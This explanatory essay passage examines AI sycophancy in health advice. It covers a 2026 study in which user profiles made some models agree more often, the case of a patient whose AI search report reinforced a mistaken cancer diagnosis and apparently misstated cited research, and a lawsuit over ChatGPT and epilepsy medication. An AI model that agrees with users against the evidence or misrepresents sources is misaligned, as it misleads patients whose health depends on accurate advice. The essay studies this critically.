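Many assistants keep a summary of what they have learned about a user. In the Meta experiment, these summaries made models somewhat more likely to agree when they shouldn't.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected the ordinary questions that 38 American students sent to a chatbot over two weeks, about 90 each on average. The researchers then asked five models to judge personal disputes from a Reddit forum, with or without a profile based on a student's conversations. They counted how often the model failed to find any fault with the person asking.

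With a profile, this agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It didn't change significantly for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. Since the disputes came from Reddit, not the students' lives, a profile gave the models no good reason to judge them differently. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when given artificial conversations, so the mere presence of earlier text may explain part of the effect in some models.

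These were disputes about behaviour rather than medical questions. A medical version should compare a user profile that records a relevant value with an equally long profile that records only hobbies. If both made the assistant more likely to accept a false belief about surgery, the cause would be familiarity with the user rather than respect for the user's values.

### The case of Joe Riley

The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a patient who acted on an assistant's mistaken advice. Joe Riley, a retired neuroscientist in Seattle, had chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a cancer of the white blood cells that often progresses slowly. In August 2024 his oncologist, Eddie Marzbani, told him it was time to start treatment. Riley asked for time to think and came back convinced that he had Richter's transformation, a rare change to a more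 aggressive cancer, and that the treatment would make it worse. Marzbani found no sign of the transformation in his symptoms, blood tests or scans.

Riley had been asking several AI tools about his illness, and he sent his oncologist a report from one of them, Perplexity, an AI search engine that cites its sources. His son Ben, who writes a newsletter about the limits of AI, forwarded the report to two experts whose research it cited. One of the experts, David Bond, didn't recognise the report's summary of his work and thought some of its percentages were made up. Both experts urged Riley to listen to his oncologist. Riley agreed to treatment only months later, when his health was failing, and was too frail to continue after a few infusions. He died in December 2025.

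Manoranjan and colleagues open their paper on mistaken diagnoses with this case and call it sycophancy, because the assistant reinforced a belief that the evidence contradicted. They may be right, but neither the news report nor Ben Riley's essay, *The role of AI in the death of my father*, quotes the questions his father asked. His father may have proposed Richter's transformation himself and received agreement. Perplexity may instead have suggested it after he listed his symptoms, which would be an error but not sycophancy. Or he may have asked how to treat Richter's transformation and received an answer that didn't question whether he had it. A researcher would need his messages to distinguish these possibilities, and would have to run them again with the mistaken belief removed.

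The case also can't show that the advice caused his death. Ben Riley writes, "I don't think AI killed my father." His father had long distrusted doctors and feared hospitals, and might have refused treatment for another reason. A competent patient may refuse treatment out of such a fear, but the father's refusal rested at least partly on false claims about his disease.

Developers and doctors often advise users to check an assistant's sources, but Riley's case shows that this safeguard can fail. Riley had scientific training, knew that these tools make mistakes, and often read the papers they cited. His son had also warned him about the tools. He still missed errors that a specialist noticed within hours. The case can't show how often this happens, because patients whom an assistant persuades to accept treatment rarely appear in the news.

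The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports on Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with severe epilepsy who died after reducing her medication with ChatGPT's help. Her parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot misled her. In 2025 she averaged more than 1,500 messages a week. The medical experiments on sycophancy lasted at most a few messages, so they provide little evidence of how an assistant's advice might change over months of conversation with someone who relies on it that heavily.
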